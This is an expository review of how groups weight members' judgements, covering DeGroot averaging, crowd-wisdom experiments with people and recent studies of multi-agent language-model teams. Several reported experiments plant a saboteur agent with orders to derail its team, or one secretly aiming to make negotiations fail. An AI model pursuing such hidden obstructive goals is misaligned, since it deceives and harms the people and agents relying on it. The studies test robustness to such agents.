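In a large group, random errors can cancel out almost completely, unless some members keep too much power. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) study groups that follow DeGroot's rule and start with independent, unbiased estimates. They prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if the most powerful member's power shrinks towards zero.

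This follows from the variance formula. If one member always keeps 10% of the power and has a standard deviation of 1, the group's standard deviation can never fall below 0.1, however many people join. Conversely, the sum of the squared shares never exceeds the largest share. So if no member's variance exceeds 25, the group's variance is at most 25 times the largest share, and it approaches zero as that share does.

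A small group of prominent members can have the same effect as one powerful person. If everyone outside a committee gives its members a combined weight of at least 0.1, the committee holds at least one eleventh of the total power, even if its members listen only to outsiders. If the committee stays the same size as the population grows, at least one member's share of power does not shrink toward zero. Golub and Jackson show that in networks where people listen equally to all their neighbours and attention is mutual, power is proportional to a person's number of neighbours, so someone can keep a lasting share of power only by keeping a lasting share of all the connections.

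People may add to this problem by giving popular neighbours extra weight. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) shows that this can stop a large group from converging to the truth, and that giving popular neighbours less weight can restore convergence.

None of this means that small groups should avoid giving skilled members more power, because the theorem describes what happens as membership grows without limit. In a committee of five, somebody must hold at least 20% of the power. Large groups can also weight members by skill without contradicting the theorem. Suppose one expert's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and everyone else's have a standard deviation of 5. The expert's best share of the power is 93% in a group of three, 74% in a group of ten, 20% in a group of 100 and 2.4% in a group of 1,000. The share shrinks because the weaker members together know more as their number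 grows, and eventually know more than the expert.

*(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) makes a similar point about a model in which people learn whom to trust. If everyone's accuracy is limited, the most influential person's power still goes to zero as the group grows. Without such a limit, one person may keep a lot of power, but only if they are so accurate that following them does no harm.

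### Does influence make crowds less accurate?

Experiments on this question seem to conflict. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in groups of 12 answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on two others and nothing on the remaining two.

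When students saw others' estimates, their own estimates became much more alike, but the group's error did not fall significantly. To interpret this, Lorenz and colleagues use an identity called the *diversity prediction theorem*:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

The three members in the first section started with estimates of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.8, and the truth was 0. Their average squared error was 0.363 and the variance of their estimates was 0.362, so the squared error of their average was the difference, 0.001. After DeGroot averaging, they all agreed on 0.07. The variance fell to zero, and the squared error was 0.005 for each member and for the group's average. Every member became more accurate, but the group's average became less accurate.

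The Zurich results follow part of this pattern. The variance fell and the group's error stayed about the same, so influence must have reduced the members' average error.

As the estimates became less diverse, the true value ended up farther from the middle of them, so an outsider consulting the group would have seen close agreement around a value that might be far off. Students who saw others' estimates also became more confident than those who did not, although their groups were not significantly more accurate.

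The result depends partly on how one combines the estimates. A few students guessed extremely high, so the arithmetic mean of the first estimates was above the truth on all six questions. Lorenz and colleagues instead measured the group's error with the geometric mean, which was below the truth on all six. They suggest that showing students the arithmetic mean pulled their estimates up towards the truth, which may explain why the group's error fell slightly.

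Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the effect of social influence on a group's estimates depends on the structure of its network. They placed 1,040 people in networks of 40, and another 320 people worked alone. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, and those in networks could revise their estimate twice after seeing the average of their neighbours' estimates. In decentralised networks, everyone had four neighbours. In centralised networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to everybody else, and the others saw only that person's estimate.

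The table gives the error of the group's average, in standard deviations of people's first estimates.

| Network | Error before exchange | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person on the same side of the average as the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No exchange | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The central person was on the right side in 30 of 57 cases, little better than chance. Centralised networks could therefore improve the group's estimate more than decentralised ones, but they could also make it worse. The decentralised groups' average error fell modestly in 12 of 13 trials.

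### Why accurate people should move less

The decentralised groups improved because people with accurate first estimates tended to revise them less, which also explains the improvement in the fixed networks in the scatter-plot experiment. Suppose the truth is 0 and two people start at 1 and 5, with an average of 3. If each moves halfway toward the other's estimate, both end at 3. If the more accurate person moves 20% of the way and the other moves 60%, they end at 1.8 and 2.6, and their average falls to 2.2.

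The tendency was fairly weak. After accounting for how far each person was from their neighbours' average, Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the error in a person's first estimate and the size of their revision. But a small difference in self-weight can make a larger difference in power. Under DeGroot's rule, if everyone receives equal attention from colleagues, power is proportional to 1/(1 − self-weight), so someone with a self-weight of 0.8 has twice the power of someone with 0.6.

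This behaviour can also reduce an error that most members share. If the 40 people in each network had made independent, unbiased errors, their average would typically have been off by about 0.12 standard deviations. It was off by 0.70, so most of the error was common to the group. Fixed weights cannot remove a bias that everyone has on average, but people who happen to be close to the truth on a particular question pull the group towards it if they keep their estimates.

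Mahjabin and Baten (2025), in *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, simulated the effects of intellectual humility, which means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and being willing to revise one's views. Humble agents lowered the weight they gave their own estimates more than other agents did when their neighbours had better evidence, and raised it more when their own evidence was better. They were also less inclined to favour members of their own political party. The agents' first estimates came from real participants in earlier experiments, including those by Lorenz and Becker.

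In the main simulations, which used politically charged questions, the collective squared error of the humble networks was 12.6% lower than that of otherwise identical networks. Humility in this model does not mean giving way more often. If everyone lowered their self-weight by the same amount, accurate members would abandon good estimates as readily as inaccurate members abandoned bad ones.

The benefit depends on how well people can judge evidence. The original participants had given no evidence, so Mahjabin and Baten assigned each agent an evidence score that tended to be higher when the agent's first estimate was more accurate. The humble agents responded more strongly to this score, so they had information about accuracy that real people might lack. The result indicates how much choosing a better self-weight could help, but not whether humble people choose better.

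### When discussion helps

People who exchange only numerical estimates have few ways to dominate, whereas in conversation someone can gain influence by talking a lot or arguing persuasively. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát therefore argue that informal discussion works like a centralised network (*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, 2021). If the dominant person is no more accurate than anyone else, the chance that they pull the group in the right direction equals the share of members whose first estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth.

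Suppose five people estimate 10, 12, 14, 16 and 98, so their average is 30. If the truth is 15, four of the five estimates fall on the same side of the average as the truth, and a randomly chosen leader has an 80% chance of pulling the group toward it. If the truth is 40, the chance is 20%. A leader on the right side can still make the group's estimate worse by pulling it past the truth, but this requires an extreme estimate and a lot of influence.

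The researchers tested this idea with data from four earlier experiments and with a new one, in which 4,000 people worked in groups of 20. Half of the groups discussed a question by chat and half exchanged only numbers. The table shows how often chat made the group's average more accurate.

| Members' first estimates | Earlier data | New experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Most on the truth's side of the average | 66% | 69% |
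| Most on the other side | 36% | 40% |

Groups were more likely to improve when their most talkative member started on the same side as the truth. But talkative members were hardly more accurate than others. The correlation between talking and accuracy was −0.01 in the earlier data and 0.05 in the new experiment. In chat, people therefore gained influence almost regardless of their skill. Message counts are only a rough measure of influence, though, and the participants were anonymous strangers who discussed a question once, so they could not learn whom to trust.

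The effect of numerical exchange depended less on where the members started, but it did not reliably help either. It improved 61% of the group estimates in the earlier data and 45% in the new experiment, where the difference from half could be due to chance. In the new experiment, groups tended to improve when accurate members revised less and to get worse when they revised more. This pattern supports the explanation for the 2017 result, but it also means the benefit depends on people knowing when their own estimates are good.

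### Errors that enter the shared record

The same influence weights can do more harm when group members hear the same mistake. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026), 600 people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds. A thermometer always showed the correct value, but participants knew only that it might be unreliable. From the second round on, they also saw one another's previous estimates.

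In some groups, the program altered each estimate separately for every person who saw it. In others, it altered the estimate once and showed everyone the same wrong number. In both cases, each alteration was up to 5 units in either direction. In a group of four, three people see each estimate, and three separate alterations partly cancel out. The error in what the group hears therefore has three times the variance when the alteration is shared.

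Groups that saw shared alterations spent more rounds agreeing closely on a wrong value, though their members did not follow peers more strongly than members of the other groups did. Averaged over the rounds, 7.5% of participants who saw shared alterations were close to their peers but at least 5 units from the truth, compared with 2.9% of those who saw separate alterations and 4.1% of those who saw unaltered estimates. Small, separate alterations therefore did no clear harm.

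Shared bias mattered here too. Before seeing anyone else's estimate, participants guessed on average 14 to 18 units too low, perhaps because the higher temperatures seemed implausible for a room. The average error of a group's first estimates predicted each member's later errors better than that member's own first error did. Averaging cancels out individual biases in opposite directions but leaves the shared bias, which discussion is least able to correct.

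### Weights that lag behind skill

Weights that were once right can become wrong when members' skills change. The reshuffle at round 11 of the scatter-plot experiment caused such changes. Suppose the group with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5 has learned the best weights, and then the first and third members swap skill levels. Until the group adjusts, the first member, whose standard deviation is now 5, still holds 49% of the power.

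| Members' shares of power | Variance before the swap | Variance after the swap | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.49 | 6.25 | 3.37 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.32 | 4.20 | 2.76 |
| Equal | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Right after the swap, the group that had learned the best weights is less accurate than one that never learned. Over a long series with such swaps, its weights beat equal ones only if they are out of date less than about 44% of the time. If they are out of date half the time, the more moderate weights in the second row do best. These are somewhat less accurate than the best weights while skills are stable, but they lose less accuracy when skills change.

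A group that judges members on their whole record adjusts particularly slowly when their skill changes. Suppose one member is right on 80% of the first 100 questions and only half the time after that, while a colleague is right 65% of the time throughout. On average, the colleague's overall record takes another 100 questions to overtake the first member's. If the group counts only the last 20 questions, it takes about ten. But short records are more affected by chance. While the first member is still right 80% of the time, the colleague looks better in about one in ten records of 20 questions, compared with fewer than one in 100 records of 100 questions.

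In the 2017 experiment by Becker and colleagues, the groups had little to gain from learning whom to follow, because accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another. The average correlation between people's errors on different questions was only 0.03 to 0.04, so a member who gained influence by being right about the sweets in a jar would have been hardly more likely than anyone else to be right about the calories in a meal.

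## Whether language-model agents learn whom to weight

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, writes replies and sometimes takes actions. Agents can discuss a question much as people do. Each answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over several speaking rounds. But an agent remembers earlier discussions only if its developers give it a memory, for example by adding past results to the text it reads.

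To benefit from its most skilled member, a group of agents has to identify that member, give its answers more weight and reach better final answers as a result. Recent experiments show that agents can manage one of these steps and still fail at the next.

### Teams that know who the expert is

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) distinguished between identifying an expert and giving the expert weight. The *identification gap* is how much better a team does when it knows which member is the expert than when it does not. The *leveraging gap* is how much better the expert does alone than a team that knows who the expert is.

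Teams of four agents completed three ranking tasks from research on human groups. In two of them, they ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, they ranked four candidates for student president. One agent in each team received all the specialist information. Each agent answered alone, discussed the ranking with the team for four rounds, and then answered again. A majority vote on the final answers decided the team's ranking. The table shows the error, which is the sum of how far each item is from its correct place.

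| Task | Expert alone | Team that knows the expert | Team that does not | Four experts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.4 | 25.1 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 30.6 | 31.8 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 1.8 |

Knowing who the expert was hardly helped teams on the two survival tasks, so almost the whole shortfall there was a leveraging gap, meaning a failure to use the expert's knowledge. On the election task, knowing who the expert was closed more than 40% of the gap between the teams' performance and the expert's. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself did not add errors.

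The researchers had already told the agents to start from the expert's ranking and avoid averaging. An automatic search for better instructions then cut the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The best instructions told agents to copy the expert exactly, which left little to discuss. These agents could therefore give an expert much more weight, but only when told to very bluntly. They ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

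Pappu and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was. They did not test human teams on the same materials, so part of the contrast may come from how the studies created expertise. Littlepage found that people can also do badly on survival tasks when nobody identifies the expert.

### Harder questions and stronger models

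Pappu and colleagues also gave 100 questions from each of five tests to teams of four different models, including stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Best single model | Team that does not know the expert | Team that knows | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
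| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The reported shortfalls range from 6.3% on MMLU-Pro to 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. Each is how far teams that did not know which member was the expert scored below the ideal team in the last column, as a percentage of the ideal team's score. The ideal team picks a correct answer whenever any member has one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the shortfall is (47.5 − 28) ÷ 47.5.

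No real team could be expected to reach this ideal, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If four agents guess at random on a question with four options, at least one is right 68% of the time, but nobody can tell which agent that is.

The teams look better when compared with the best single model. Teams that knew which member was the expert beat that model on four of the five tests. The other teams did not beat it on any test, but they came within two points on all except MATH-500.

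Knowing the expert was unusually valuable here because the researchers chose the expert separately for each question, naming an agent with the right answer if there was one. A team that always copied the named agent would have reached the ideal. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, teams gained more from being told who the expert was than they still lost by not always following that agent. The conclusion that teams mainly fail to use experts they know about therefore fits the survival tasks better than these tests. Neither set of experiments tested learning, since agents carried no weights or results from one task to the next.

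### Compromise and team size

To find out why teams did not follow known experts, Pappu and colleagues had another model classify what agents did in 30 discussions of each ranking task. On the Moon and election tasks, teams fell further short when non-experts proposed more compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69) and when the expert gave way more often (0.58 and 0.61). They did better when non-experts deferred. The pattern was similar on the yacht task but not statistically significant.

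In one Moon discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit should stay low in the ranking because the team would be on the light side of the Moon and spacesuits control temperature. Another agent called these points valid and then proposed moving the unit up to about eighth place as a compromise.

These correlations do not prove that compromise caused the errors, because agents may compromise more when an expert argues badly. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

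The shortfall grew on all three tasks as team size rose from two to four to eight agents, even when the agents knew who the expert was. Near-equal weights would produce this pattern, because an expert's share of an equal average falls from a half to an eighth. Near-equal weights also limit the damage from a bad member. Teams lost little accuracy on the two survival tasks when one agent received the worst possible ranking and orders to sabotage them.

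### What gives an agent influence

In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) estimated influence weights by fitting the Friedkin-Johnsen model to discussions among five agents. In this model, members stay attached to their first opinions. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen2.5 models and discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. Each agent's judgement consisted of a probability for each option.

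The model fitted the discussions well, but its weights varied a lot from question to question. Different agents could therefore lead on different questions.

To see which agents led, the researchers defined an agent's confidence as

1 − (entropy of its probabilities) ÷ log(number of options)

Confidence is 0 if the agent gives every option the same probability and 1 if it is certain. With four options, an agent that gives its favourite 70% and each of the others 10% has a confidence of 0.32. If it gives its favourite 97% and each of the others 1%, its confidence is 0.88.

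An agent's confidence, especially relative to the other agents, was among the strongest predictors of its influence. The probability an agent gave the correct answer also predicted its influence, as did its agreement with the majority and the role in its instructions, such as doctor or careless student. Confident agents changed their answers less, and the most stubborn agents tended to have the most influence. Together, such variables explained about 70% of the variation in influence. They also predicted with 90% accuracy whether an agent would be the most influential, but in a group of five, always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time.

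As in human groups, confidence is a useful guide only if it reflects accuracy. Bause and colleagues show that weights that change with the question beat fixed weights if they lower the members' weighted average error by more than they reduce the benefit of averaging diverse opinions. But such weights can improve one measure of accuracy while worsening another. Suppose each of five agents is the expert on a different fifth of the questions. On each question, the expert assigns the right answer a probability of 90%, while the other four assign 25% to each of the four options. The equal average gives the right answer 38%, more than any other option, so a group that picks the option with the highest average is always correct. If the group instead follows one agent on each question and chooses the wrong agent half the time, its squared error falls from 0.51 to 0.38, but it picks the right answer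 only about 63% of the time.

More skilled agents can also have more influence even when no one judges their skill. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 24 agents repeatedly exchanged meaningless five-letter labels. In each exchange, one agent looked at the last 20 labels it had heard and said a label, which another agent added to its own memory. The researchers mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and filled each model's memory with its own label at the start. In all seven families, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label, although no label was correct. With two models, the stronger one's label won 67% to 83% of the time in four families. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, fairly close to chance.

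This is probably because larger models more consistently repeat the most common label in their memory, so a few labels from other agents change their output less. A stronger model may therefore gain influence in an ordinary discussion partly because it changes its answers less readily. A correlation between influence and skill in a mixed group does not by itself show that the agents have recognised skill.

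Agents respond to information about a peer's skill when they are told it. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, gave three small models a question, the model's own earlier answer and a peer's argument for a different answer. Describing the peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record multiplied the odds that the model would prefer the peer's answer by 1.8 to 6.7. Calling the peer a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public multiplied them by at most 2.2. All three models gave less weight to a professor with a poor record than to a peer with no description.

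The models also favoured answers labelled as their own. When Batra and colleagues labelled a peer's text as the model's own previous answer, without changing the text, the odds in favour of that answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, so a high self-weight can come from the label alone.

These effects did little for accuracy when three copies of one model debated. Compared with a majority vote on their first answers, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two models and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount for the other. Compared with agents that reconsidered alone, debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often. The researchers measured how much independent evidence three agents provide as

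3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left this number at 1.02 to 1.07, so three agreeing agents were worth barely more than one. Agents that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

### Learning from a peer's record

Outside the laboratory, agents aren't given a reliable description of each peer's skill. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could infer that skill from peers' answers to earlier questions. Before each new question, an agent read five past questions and its peers' answers to them. It wasn't shown the correct answers, so it had to judge the peers' answers itself.

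In a preliminary test, one of two peers was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained small models by rewarding correct final answers, and then swapped the peers' behaviour on the new question. A model that relied on the peers' records would have adopted the formerly reliable peer's wrong answer. With the peers' reasoning visible, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7% on mathematics and 32.4% on coding. The model depended heavily on its peers but chose between them by how good their current answers looked.

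Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. The agent first reads only the record and names the most reliable peer. It then reads the new question, the peers' new answers, and its own summary instead of the record. Large models named the right peer more than 85% of the time without special training, and small models learned to do so when the researchers rewarded them for it. Swapping the peers now lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40%, which shows that it acted on what it had inferred.

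The benefit for accuracy varied. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 40 science questions from GPQA when agents saw four peers' answers but not their reasoning. The ordinary peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models. In the deceptive condition, one peer was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers.

| Model | Alone | Ordinary peers, no record | Ordinary peers, record | Deceptive peers, no record | Deceptive peers, record |
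|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 55.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Each question is worth 2.5 percentage points, so GPT-5.2 answered only two more questions correctly with the record in each setting, which could easily be chance. The small model gained much more. Gemini 3 Pro answered two fewer correctly with ordinary peers, perhaps because the best peer, Gemini 3 Flash, has similar knowledge and makes similar mistakes. With deceptive peers, following the right one guarantees a perfect score.

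Five questions were enough to find the best peer only because the peers differed so much in skill. With smaller differences, agents would need a much longer record, as people do.

### Remembering whom to consult

A program can also keep the record for the agents and choose whom each one reads. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), six copies of the same model answered questions that required evidence from two passages. Two agents each held one of these passages, and the other four held irrelevant ones. The same two agents held the evidence throughout, so "skill" here meant having useful information. In each of three rounds, a program chose one peer for each agent, and the agent read that peer's short answer and could revise its own.

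The selection program saw the correct answer after every revision. If s is the score of an agent's answer, the program credited the choice of peer with

½ × [(new s − old s) + new s]

so it rewarded both improving an answer and keeping a good one. It then favoured peers with high expected rewards, plus a bonus for those it knew little about.

After 40 questions, Chu and colleagues either kept the program's memory or erased it, then continued with 40 new questions. They repeated this 12 times for each of two models. With the memory kept, agents more often read another agent that held evidence, by 4.9 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and 4.1 with Gemma-4-31B. Their final answers did not clearly improve. On a 0 to 100 scale of how well an answer's words match the correct answer, scores with the memory were 1.3 points lower for Qwen (95% interval for the change −3.2 to 0.6) and 0.2 points higher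 for Gemma (−0.6 to 1.0).

Most of the potential benefit was lost when agents revised their answers. With the memory, Qwen agents saw an answer better than their own in 20.9% of readings, compared with 18.7% without it. But when the two answers differed, agents adopted the peer's only about a quarter of the time. If they adopted better answers at the same rate, the memory would have led to a better answer in about one additional reading in 180. An experiment of this size would be unlikely to detect such a small gain.

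The language models did not choose well when the researchers let them pick whom to read during the first 40 questions. Although the models saw each peer's average reward so far, Qwen's choices were no better than random. Gemma's were somewhat better, but almost every agent kept reading the same peer.

A memory can also become outdated. In another experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, Chu and colleagues moved the evidence to two agents that had previously held irrelevant passages. Using the old memory then lowered the score by 1.5 points (interval −2.8 to −0.2), compared with by 0.1 when the evidence stayed where it was. The difference between these effects was too uncertain to show that moving the evidence caused the harm.

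### Trust that agents do not use

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied negotiation, in which a good result is an acceptable deal rather than a correct answer. Five agents, each with private priorities, negotiated over five issues with four options each. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail. The same agents played 20 games of up to 15 rounds. Between games, each agent kept only a score from 0 to 1 for its trust in each of the others.

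The agents updated these scores in one of three ways. They could rate the others on five set measures, use their own criteria, or count each agent's helpful and unhelpful actions, from which a formula computed the score. The formula adds one to each count, like the Bayesian rule for records of correct answers, and gives games less weight as they get older.

In the setting with more hard bargainers, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth game, depending on the model and method. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. The table shows results for Grok 4.1 Fast in the other setting, using the counting method.

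| What agents had | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores | 35.5% |
| The same scores, with instructions for using them | 66.0% |
| Scores formed while following the instructions | 68.5% |
| Instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Instructions, with random scores | 55.5% |

The jump from 35.5% to 66.0% came from using the same scores differently, but the instructions worked much less well with scores that contained no information about the saboteur. Sarker and colleagues call the deals lost through poor use of trust the *trust-agreement gap*.

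A deal could pass with the votes of the four honest agents, so the saboteur could not block it alone. Yet some honest agents reasoned that a deal would fail because the saboteur would reject it. Agents could therefore recognise an obstructive member and still let that member's expected vote decide their own.

Gemini 2.5 Flash generally identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok when both used their own criteria, but it gained less. Its best result was an increase from 36.5% to 52.5%, and its instructions made no significant difference. The problem does not affect every model equally, since DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached deals in more than 94% of games without any trust scores.

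### Weights that the system computes

Developers can avoid relying on agents' own judgement of one another by computing the weights for them. In Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, the system decides which peers each agent reads in each round. It calculates the weight of agent i for agent j as

ability × confidence × difference of views ÷ lack of participation

and agent j reads only peers whose weight is at least average. The system estimates ability from the size of agent i's model and its training data, and takes confidence from the agent's own reports. Difference of views measures how unlike agent j's answers agent i's have been, so the formula favours disagreement over repetition.

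Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 69.4% over eight tests with this method, compared with 60.5% when every model read all the others. The models were so similar that their estimated abilities can hardly have differed, so those estimates probably contributed little. Choosing peers only by self-reported confidence gave 62.1%. Leaving out difference of views and participation gave 66.7%, which suggests that exposure to different opinions helped. The system got no feedback on whether an agent had been right and started afresh on every question, so its weights could not follow a record of skill.

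In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a system that keeps a record of each agent's reputation, mainly to protect groups from malicious agents. After each task, the system updates an agent's reputation based on how good its answer seems to have been. It doesn't have the correct answer, so it estimates quality from agreement with the other agents and a small language model's assessment. On the next task, it uses reputation and a check of each agent's current answer to select seven of ten agents and weight their answers. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, since copies tend to share mistakes.

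The table compares the system with the best of seven alternatives when no agent was malicious.

| Task | Best alternative | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers | 59.25% | 66.75% |
| Naming emotions, exact matches | 21.50% | 21.75% |
| Naming emotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% |
| Programming, correct solutions | 79.50% | 77.75% |

On three of these four measures, a plain majority vote was the best alternative. Four reputation systems based on past performance did not beat it there, even though some groups mixed strong and weak models. The gain in mathematics may therefore come more from checking the current answer than from reputation, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the two separately. They also used stored answers with no discussion, so reputation affected only the final vote, not how far one agent moved towards another.
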